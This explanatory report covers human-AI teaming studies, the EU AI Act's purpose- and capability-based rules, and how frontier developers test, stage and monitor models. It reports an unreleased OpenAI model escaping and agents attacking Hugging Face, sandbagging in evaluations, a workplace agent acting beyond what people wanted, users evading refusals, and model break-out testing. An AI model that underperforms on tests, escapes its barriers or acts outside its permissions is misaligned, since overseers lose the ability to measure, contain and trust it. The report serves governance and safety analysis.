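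The 2024 analysis is consistent with this. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it. If so, better models could make this kind of partnership harder, because the AI will be stronger more often.

The newer analysis has some weaknesses. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual in other ways. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task tended to do better, but Vaccaro and colleagues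 stress that this finding is exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

If people are the bottleneck when AI is stronger, one option is to let the AI coordinate the work. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides up a task and calls on a person only when it needs human judgement, private information or permission. They had 32 people try both this system and an ordinary arrangement in which the person led, with half planning trips and half outlining stories. They report that the new system improved performance and lightened the workload on tasks where AI has the advantage, so the most effective way to work with an AI partner might sometimes be to act as its tool. But the system was also instructed to encourage people and sound like a partner, so the benefit may not come only from letting the AI lead. Tang and colleagues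 say that "tool" refers here to coordination, and that the person keeps their authority.

### An agent that joins the team chat

Most of these experiments last less than a day and involve one person and a system that waits for requests. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent with much more initiative. "Team Agent" joined the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It answered when people tagged it, but it could also schedule meetings, file bugs and message people unprompted. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses.

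The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams. They chose both enthusiasts and critics, so the interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does. The agent's developers are among the paper's co-authors, but they saw only the findings and anonymised quotations.

Some users found the agent very useful. It recovered a design document that a team had overlooked in chat a month earlier, and it found a bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. But it also treated old notes and drafts as current policy. One morning, developers found many comments about "contradictions" that were only differences between successive drafts. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

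In another case, somebody said in chat that a poster was going well and that they couldn't wait to show it to everyone. The agent promptly posted a link to the unfinished poster, which its author didn't want anyone to see yet. A human colleague would probably have understood this from the conversation. Doing so takes a little theory of mind, but nobody had explicitly asked the agent what the author wanted.

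The agent also changed how people behaved towards one another. It sent some of them private messages about their tone, and once mistook a sarcastic joke for a real complaint. Several people felt watched, and some moved conversations to private chats the agent couldn't see. Another user noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues stopped responding because they assumed someone was dealing with the problem.

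People disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a member of another insisted that teammates are human. But several agreed that it should earn its freedom to act the way a new employee does, by handling easy tasks well. Qadri and colleagues also recommend this.

The advice is sensible, but it may work less well for an AI system than for a person. One user pointed out that the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, in a combination rare in people. An employee who can debug a difficult program can usually be trusted not to tag the vice-president. The team can't assume the same of the agent, so they would have to build trust in it separately for each kind of task. They might also have to start again after a major update to the model.

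### Five weeks with the same AI teammate

Working relationships take time to develop. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of university students, 48 people in all, over five weeks. Each team chatted once a week for about ten minutes with Alex Ivy, an AI teammate that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Software monitored the conversation and prompted the agent to contribute when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or somebody fell silent. In nine teams the agent challenged the group's ideas. In the other eight it encouraged quiet members to speak but wasn't allowed to propose solutions.

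Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the other agent in every session, and some described it as an "annoying cheerleader". Yet students who worked with it used words such as "teammate" more often in their spoken reflections. They also rated their teams lower than the other teams did at first, and higher by the end, on combining ideas and dealing with disagreement. Someone who evaluated the two agents after one session would have missed this change.

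It is hard to tell whether the supportive agent caused the improvement. Every team had an agent, so there is no evidence of how the students would have fared without one. The teams that found their agent least helpful improved most, and Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have bonded over putting up with it. The ratings measured students' impressions of the teamwork, not the quality of their work, and the main analysis used only four sessions.

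Students' trust in AI before the course didn't predict their opinions of the agent, which depended on how it behaved in each session. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that people will believe what they want to about AI. However, the ratings tracked how much the agent wrote, which doesn't necessarily make it a good teammate.

### Delegation, misplaced trust and consequences

One critic, the education researcher Mutlu Cukurova, cited by Nixon and colleagues, regards much of what people call collaboration with AI as consultation, delegation or instruction, because the two sides don't negotiate or develop an understanding of each other. Qadri and colleagues cite a review of 53 experiments on human-AI teams, and nearly half of those experiments studied an assistant that carried out one person's commands. Someone who gives a coding agent a task and comes back when it has finished is also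 delegating.

This is a good objection to the way people use the word, but it doesn't rule out partnership. One product may use a model to carry out instructions, while another uses the same model to challenge a group's assumptions. Delegation may also be the better choice, since a person who can't improve on a system's work has no practical reason to collaborate with it.

Another objection is that people trust a system too much when it seems like a colleague. This happened when Team Agent's reactions were followed by silence, and people relied on help that wasn't coming. Calling the system a tool may not prevent this. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) held three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers for *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* and found that how people described AI systems often differed from how they related to them in practice. People can sincerely describe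 a chatbot as a tool and still treat it much like a person.

The meta-analyses suggest that too little trust is also a problem. When a pair does worse than the AI would have done alone, the person must have spoiled good answers more often than they corrected bad ones. A partnership requires people to trust the AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, and calling it a tool or a partner doesn't ensure that.

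The objection about consequences is harder to answer. Teams hold their members to account partly because people care about their reputations and feel shame, and Qadri and colleagues point out that an AI system has no such stakes. A company can retrain an agent or switch it off after a serious mistake, but it has no good reason to think that the agent fears either. The agent could still help people find out what happened by keeping a good record, but answering for a mistake usually involves more than that, such as apologising, paying for the damage or losing one's job.

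### Whether acting like a partner is enough

Yan accepts that AI systems lack consciousness and "shared intentionality", the human ability to form a joint intention to do something together. In Yan's view, an AI system therefore can't be an authentic collaborator, but it can be a functional one. It can take turns, adopt a useful role, respond to a person's stated goals and help achieve a good result. Yan argues that designers should aim for this instead of trying to build a conscious partner.

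This seems a reasonable answer to the objection about minds, since a student who learns more from arguing with an AI peer benefits whether or not the peer understands the argument. Yan also cites the 2024 meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI can do better together than either does alone. That was true under some conditions, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, so a functional partnership has to be demonstrated case by case.

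The functional view is much less informative about accountability. Yan's account of collaboration includes it, but a list of visible behaviours such as turn-taking leaves it out. A system can perform every other part of the role well and still leave somebody else to bear the consequences of its mistakes. That person may not know they have this responsibility, especially if everyone has come to think of the agent as a member of the team.

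Qadri and colleagues conclude that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" is too simple, because "tool" suggests that a company can carry on as before and "teammate" suggests that the usual ways of holding colleagues to account will work. They would rather treat agents as a new kind of participant in an organisation, with their own permissions, actions that people can trace and undo, and a clear statement of who is responsible for what the agents do. People are still responsible, as they are with a tool, but the researchers also take into account that an agent in a shared workspace may get instructions from many people at once. One user of Team Agent compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. A team using such an agent has to decide whose instructions count before it can decide who should answer for the results.

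## Rules that depend on a stated purpose, and what happens when the use changes

Regulators mostly avoid the question of whether an AI agent is a tool or a colleague by asking what the maker sold the product for. A company that sells a wristband to count joggers' heartbeats is selling a gadget, but if it advertises the same wristband as a way to detect heart disease, it is selling a medical device. European and American regulators then expect evidence that the device works. The purpose the company states determines the product's risk class, which in turn determines the company's duties.

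Basing rules on a product's stated purpose lets a company know its duties before the first sale, and regulators don't have to test everything the product might do. This works best when a product does little besides what its maker sold it for, which is not true of a foundation model. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out that "intended purpose" comes from EU product safety law and fits systems such as ChatGPT poorly, because they have no specific purpose.

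### The AI Act's classes and dates

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, applies this method to AI. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and requires certain systems to disclose that people are dealing with AI. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. The others are intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control.

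The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. It defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. An ability that nobody specified is therefore not part of the system's performance in the legal sense, however good the system is at it.

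The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that could be expected to result from people's behaviour or from interaction with other systems. But a provider has to manage the risk of such misuse mainly when its system is already high-risk. If a company can easily foresee that customers will use its chatbot to rank job applicants, that alone does not bring it under the high-risk rules.

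The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) may narrow this gap. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, providers of systems with several potential uses are expected to describe those uses consistently in all their materials. Another firm, PLMJ, says the draft blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and recognises that many capabilities become apparent only in use. The guidelines won't be binding, and the provider of a general assistant may still not know how many possible uses to treat as intended.

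In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
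| December 2, 2026 | New bans concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

### When a change calls for a new assessment

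Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will keep using the system.

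Under the EU AI Act, a change to a system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. A new scaffold around a model could plausibly count too. The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in its documentation.

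A change to the system triggers each of these rules. If a user discovers an ability that a model had from the start, its weights and software are the same, so on the plain wording nobody has modified anything. The provider may have to address the discovery under its monitoring duties, but the discovery alone doesn't require a new assessment. Inference gain is harder to classify. A customer who lets a model write ten times as many tokens before answering has changed a setting, and the Act does not specify whether that changes the system or is just a way of using it.

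*Article 25*, in the European Commission's official copy, also transfers the provider's duties to another company if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must give its successor technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

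The 2026 amendment spelled out this duty to help and made providers that neglect it liable to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It also kept a large exception, under which a provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### A writing assistant that rejects job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a software firm sells in the EU a writing assistant built on another company's general-purpose model. The assistant's instructions and advertising mention emails, reports and letters. None of these uses is in Annex III, so the assistant is not high-risk. The software firm has some disclosure duties, and the model company has separate duties for the model. A supermarket chain that buys the assistant for its office staff has to do little more than help them learn about AI.

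The chain's recruitment team then starts pasting in job applications and asking the assistant to rank them. Nobody has changed the software, but Annex III covers systems intended for filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so this is a high-risk use. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly involves profiling. Under Article 25, the chain becomes the provider if it has modified the assistant's intended purpose.

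"Intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, and the chain can't change what the software firm says its product is for. Read literally, the definition would leave a deployer no way to change the purpose, and this part of Article 25 would hardly ever apply to deployers. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the chain's own decision to use the software differently as the change. It is less clear what would count as such a decision. A written policy of ranking every application would presumably be enough, but one manager trying it once might not be, even though the applicants involved would be affected just as much.

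As provider, the chain needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system whose inner workings it has never seen. It is also still the deployer, so it has to tell applicants about the ranking and appoint competent people to oversee it. The software firm must help unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. It could do that with one sentence in its terms, and a cautious firm has good reason to include one. The duties would then fall on the chain, which is less able to carry them out than the firm. In defence of the exception, the chain also gets a warning from that sentence, and could instead buy a product designed and assessed for recruitment.

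Next, the chain's IT department connects the assistant to the applicant database and to email, and lets it reject the lowest-ranked applicants without anyone checking. This changes the system's role more than any earlier step did, because it now makes decisions instead of giving advice, but its risk class stays the same because recruitment was already high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines also deal with interconnected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing the work among several agents probably wouldn't take the system out of that class.

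The chain's duties now depend on whether it has made a substantial modification. If its first assessment assumed that a person would review each ranking, automatic rejection removes the oversight that assessment relied on, and the chain has to carry out a new assessment, again by itself. If the first assessment had mentioned a plan to automate rejections later, the chain could argue that it had foreseen the change and doesn't need a new assessment. The Act doesn't say how specific such a plan has to be.

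The chain could reach nearly the same position without changing the software. Suppose a recruiter has to confirm every rejection but has 400 to get through before lunch. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, describe a similar shift in finance, where credit-scoring algorithms classed as "decision-support tools" gradually came to make the decisions because human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. Because the chain would not have modified the system in any obvious sense, a regulator would have to show that the chain had failed to oversee it properly.

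The Act requires a system that people can oversee effectively. It doesn't require a person to approve each rejection, so regular monitoring and a way to stop the system might be enough. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is stricter. It generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The GDPR also applies now, while the AI Act's recruitment rules are more than a year away.

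If the chain begins ranking applicants before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to its system only after a "significant change" in the design. Adding email and a database probably qualifies, but the Act does not define the phrase. Companies therefore have some reason to introduce such systems early and avoid changing their design.

The model company can also make changes. If it replaces the underlying model with a more capable one, the rankings may change overnight, and the chain may not know why. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. But the chain bought office software, so its contract is unlikely to include such terms.

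The Commission must issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as planned. The guidelines could settle several of these questions, especially how specific a planned change must be.

### Duties that depend on capability

The Act instead defines general-purpose models by what they can do, as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that providers must document technical information about their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

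The EU AI Act gives providers of the most capable models further duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing "systemic" risks, which could affect society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. These duties don't depend on a stated purpose, so they are better suited than purpose-based rules to abilities that nobody specified.

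These rules are less well suited to models still in the laboratory. The definition leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. On a plain reading, that excludes the unreleased research model that OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face attack. The Commission reads the systemic-risk duties as covering a model's whole life, including its development, but it's uncertain how that would apply to a model that never goes on sale.

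A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines that it released on July 18, 2025, the Commission set a threshold for this. If $C_0$ is the computation used to train the original model and $C_m$ the computation used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

$$C_m > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_0.$$

If a modifier doesn't know $C_0$, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOPs, or a third of $10^{25}$ FLOPs if the original model is one with systemic risk. A modifier's duties are limited to the modification. The Commission acknowledged that few companies would currently reach the threshold.

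The threshold is easy to apply but has little to do with how much a modification improves a model. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, but Davidson and colleagues found that it often brings large gains. For a model that took $10^{25}$ FLOPs to train, the one-third threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, while 1% is $10^{23}$. A company could improve the model considerably with less than a thirtieth of the threshold amount. If it added only tools or a scaffold, it would use no training compute. The original provider keeps its duties for the original model, but it may know nothing about the improvement.

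The 2026 amendment took capability into account in another way, by banning certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider can't escape the ban by calling its product a general image editor. An ability that nobody could have foreseen would not count at first, but once users report it, the provider needs safeguards that correct the misuse. This approach is practical for a harm that legislators can describe precisely, but it would be much harder to write such a rule for every harmful thing a general-purpose system might learn to do.

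### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators in the United States have had to deal with AI that improves after approval. A device maker normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve some future changes along with the original device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

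A plan describes the changes the maker intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the scores a new version must reach. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again if it follows the procedure. The FDA wants the changes to be specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use.

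A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which proposed an early version of the idea, illustrates the limit with hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, and a new version that does so is within the plan. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the maker wants to claim this, the maker has to go back to the FDA.

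An unforeseen ability could sometimes still fit a plan, because the maker has to predict which result will improve but not how the software will improve it. For example, retraining might teach the alarm software to use a pattern in the heartbeat that no doctor had noticed. If the only effect is fewer false alarms, the tests in the plan already measure it. An ability to do something new can't fit, because no one could have written a test for it. A plan that allowed "any useful new function" would require the FDA to approve something that nobody had described.

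The supermarket chain could use a similar plan. It might say in its first assessment that the assistant will start rejecting applicants only after recruiters have reviewed 2,000 of its rankings and overturned fewer than 1% of its proposed rejections, and that recruiters will then check 50 rejections a week. This would be much better than a vague statement that the chain intends to automate. But if the assistant turned out to be able to infer past illness from gaps in people's careers, the plan would not permit the chain to use this ability, nor would it reveal that the assistant was already using it.

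### Regulating by degree

Engin and Hand think that fixed categories are no longer enough when systems and their roles keep changing. They propose "dimensional governance", in which regulators would track a system along three dimensions: decision authority (how far the system rather than a person makes the decisions), process autonomy (how independently the system works), and accountability (who answers for the result, and how clearly). Regulators would set thresholds on these dimensions and adjust them as evidence accumulates.

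Their main example is a system that helps a city dispatch emergency services. At first people make the decisions, and it's clear who is responsible. As the city expands the system, it acts more independently in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. The system's purpose stays the same, so a category based on purpose would not reflect the change.

Categories can be based on continuous measures. Body mass index is continuous, but doctors call 25 or more "overweight" and 30 or more "obese". Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cutoff for a loan as the economy changes. Similarly, a regulator might keep "high-risk" as a category but apply it to systems that gain authority as well as to those with a listed purpose.

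*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a simpler scale of five levels, each defined by the role left for the user. The last column of the table applies each level to recruitment.

| Level | User's role | What it might mean in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The recruiter makes every decision and asks for summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | The recruiter and the system share the work and revise each other's judgements |
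| 3 | Consultant | The system runs the selection and asks the recruiter which qualities matter |
| 4 | Approver | The system asks for permission before it sends rejections |
| 5 | Observer | The system rejects applicants, and the recruiter can watch and stop it |

Partnership is closest to level 2, so more autonomy can make a system less of a partner. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice, so a new ability doesn't by itself raise a system's level. They suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment.

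Such a certificate would have caught the supermarket chain's last step, a move from about level 1 to level 5 that left the risk class unchanged. It is less useful for a product that can work at several levels, such as Claude Code, which needs approval for each step in some sessions and runs freely in others. Certifying it for level 5 would reveal little about how people use it, and certifying it for level 1 would forbid much of what they bought it for.

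### The difficulty of enforcing a sliding measure

Categories are easier to enforce because a court can usually decide whether a company sold or used a system for recruitment. To decide whether a system has too much authority, the court needs a way to measure authority and a threshold that was in force at the time. Companies also need to know the rules before they act. Engin and Hand mention that changes to the diagnostic threshold for autism in 1987 and 1994 directly affected how many people were diagnosed. If a regulator moved a legal threshold in the same way, a company could break the law without changing anything it does.

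Engin and Hand recognise this danger. They compare it to a problem in statistics, where a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too flexible fits random noise as if it were a pattern. They want thresholds to change deliberately, in response to substantial changes in AI rather than every minor fluctuation. That is sensible, but the thresholds would sometimes be out of date, which is also their complaint about categories.

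The AI Act already regulates by degree in one area, since its thresholds for general-purpose models depend on training computation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper proposed a threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOPs for counting as a general-purpose model. The final guidelines, issued within months, set it at $10^{23}$. Companies could adapt to this tenfold change because they knew the figure before the duties began and can calculate the training computation of their own models. A sliding measure can therefore be enforceable if people can calculate it in advance and agree on the result.

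Authority is much harder to measure. Suppose the chain's recruiters confirm 98% of the rejections the assistant proposes. They may be reading each application carefully and finding that the assistant is nearly always right, or they may be clicking without reading. An auditor could find out by planting 20 obviously wrong rejections among 1,000 real ones. If the recruiters catch 18 of them, they are still making the decisions, but if they catch only 2, the assistant is effectively making them, regardless of how the chain documents the process. This test is practical for recruitment, where the auditor knows which planted rejections are wrong, but less so for a coding agent that takes thousands of small steps with no agreed right answer.

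A regulator could also keep the categories and add a rule about changes in role, such as requiring a new assessment whenever a high-risk system starts making a decision that a person used to make. That would cover automatic rejections without requiring anyone to place the assistant on a scale, and it would apply even if the chain had vaguely "foreseen" the change. It would still miss the recruiter who confirms 400 rejections in a morning, because a person is still formally making the decision.

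## Testing and monitoring a system whose abilities keep changing

A rule that requires a new assessment when a system changes is useful only if somebody notices the change and can measure it. Developers do most of their testing before release, but customers keep adding tools and computing time afterwards. The test results can therefore go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same.

### What a test before release can establish

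A model that breaks into a practice network during a test has shown that it can do so. A model that fails has shown only that it couldn't do so with the prompts, tools and computing time the testers gave it. Write $s(e)$ for the model's success rate with elicitation method $e$, $T$ for the methods the testers tried, and $A$ for all the methods anybody might use, including those in $T$. Then

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in A} s(e).$$

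Testers measure what a system can do with the methods they use, but the danger depends on what it can do with the best method available, which can increase after release whenever someone invents a better one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most dangerous abilities, therefore treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Testers can underestimate a model's abilities by leaving out a simple technique. In an October 2024 entry in its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best (Anthropic, 2026). If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated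 its models, and began to track such gaps.

A short test can miss an ability that a model shows only rarely, as it can with arithmetic in small models. A model that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts would produce about 1,000 successes if users made a million attempts after release.

Developers try to make the lower bound as high as they can. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its strongest settings and the best available scaffolds, and may also fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights. A model might still do worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or by assuming a cautiously high score.

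If an attack requires a certain step, and skilled testers with plenty of time can't get the model to perform it, the whole attack is probably beyond the model for now. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, although a high score on them doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached such a level because the company couldn't rule it out.

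In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that after a few days of testing GPT-6 Astra, it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. By September 1 the company had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

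A developer could leave a safety margin for later improvements. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. One good scaffold, of the kind Davidson and colleagues reviewed, might use up nearly all of that margin.

### Missed abilities, failed safeguards and costlier mistakes

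Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight based on a model's abilities can fail. In elicitation failure, the developer does not discover a dangerous ability. In mitigation failure, the developer discovers the ability but cannot contain it. The third is overhang cost, an increase in the harm from missing an ability. An "overhang" is ability that the model has but nobody has yet drawn out.

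A simple formula shows how these failures combine. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. Let $q$ be the chance that the tests miss it, and $m$ the chance that the safeguards fail if the tests find it. Let $D$ be the harm in the first case and $D'$ the harm in the second. The expected harm is

$$H = qD + (1-q)\,mD'.$$

With $q = 10\%$, $m = 5\%$ and harm of \$100 million in either case, $H$ is \$14.5 million. If the next model is more powerful and a missed ability would do \$1 billion of harm, $H$ rises to about \$105 million. Halving the chance of a miss would only lower $H$ to about \$55 million, so a developer could improve its tests considerably and still face more risk than before.

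Scaffolds make tests more likely to miss an ability, because a developer can't try every scaffold that its customers and attackers might build. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex one around Claude Code in 2025. Safeguards become less effective if extra computing time lets open-weight models catch up with the developer's own model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, and its safeguards are easier to remove, so a user can switch to one when the developer's model refuses to help with an attack.

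Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than what the most is that it could ever do. For example, testers might find out what three programmers with \$50,000 could achieve in two months. This question has a definite answer, but the answer will change as computing becomes cheaper and better scaffolds spread, so the developer still has to decide when to test again.

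### When companies promise to test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety policies before the 2026 revisions. Most of the triggers in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The six-monthly decision comes from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

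| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | A decision "once every six months" on whether to update its report on its most capable models |
| A stronger model | An analysis when a public model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days for certain internal models | Every frontier model it plans to release |
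| New software or conditions of use | No separate trigger | A much more capable agentic system, or "any significant change in the deployment conditions" |
| Unexpected gain | No separate trigger for a model already released | An update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models, so they could eventually cover the effects of a new scaffold. But each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If somebody published a powerful scaffold just after the date a report describes, Anthropic could leave it out of its reports for about seven months without breaking the policy.

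Testing more often isn't always better. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods for eliciting the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

OpenAI's triggers cover more kinds of change, but they use words such as "significant", so the company must judge whether a change qualifies. The company can also skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. The first exception is circular if the company hasn't run new tests to find out whether capabilities have changed.

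Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company promises to watch for these levels "throughout the model lifecycle". In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. The newsletter frontierrisk welcomed the new levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but objected that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

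None of the triggers in the table is a fixed amount of training computation, which matters more for deciding which models the laws cover. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI was proposing a different numerical trigger. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit, measured by perplexity and other tests. Perplexity is calculated from loss, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would presumably miss gains from most scaffolds too, since giving a model a new debugger does not make it better at predicting text.

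A trigger also matters less if no action follows from it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

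OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might already have Critical capability.

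### Releasing a model in stages

Staged access lets a company learn from a small group of users before it exposes everyone to a model's abilities. In 2026, Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI mainly limited what most people could do with Astra. OpenAI began rolling out Astra to a small set of organizations on September 3 and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

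The first approach doesn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests, but it leaves out many people who could use the model for defence. In its cybersecurity plan of April 2026, OpenAI argued against both unrestricted release and confining such abilities to a few selected organisations. The second approach helps more people, but it fails if users can get around the refusals.

Restricted access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, although other models might have found some of them. The number of attacks the restriction prevented is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with the model. The restriction also couldn't stop rivals from developing similar models, as Anthropic expected them to. Staged release therefore seems to give defenders more time, and its value depends on how quickly people repair the flaws they find.

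Limits on customers also can't prevent harm that a model causes before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since added stages before release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to release. Frontier models have no live internet access during training, and OpenAI looks for weaknesses in its barriers by repeatedly having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

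OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admitted that new abilities make this harder to do rigorously for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

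### Monitoring and the duty to report

A company can limit the damage from an ability it missed if it sees the ability in use. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. The company now requires monitoring of every token in its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing cost. By November it was monitoring frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

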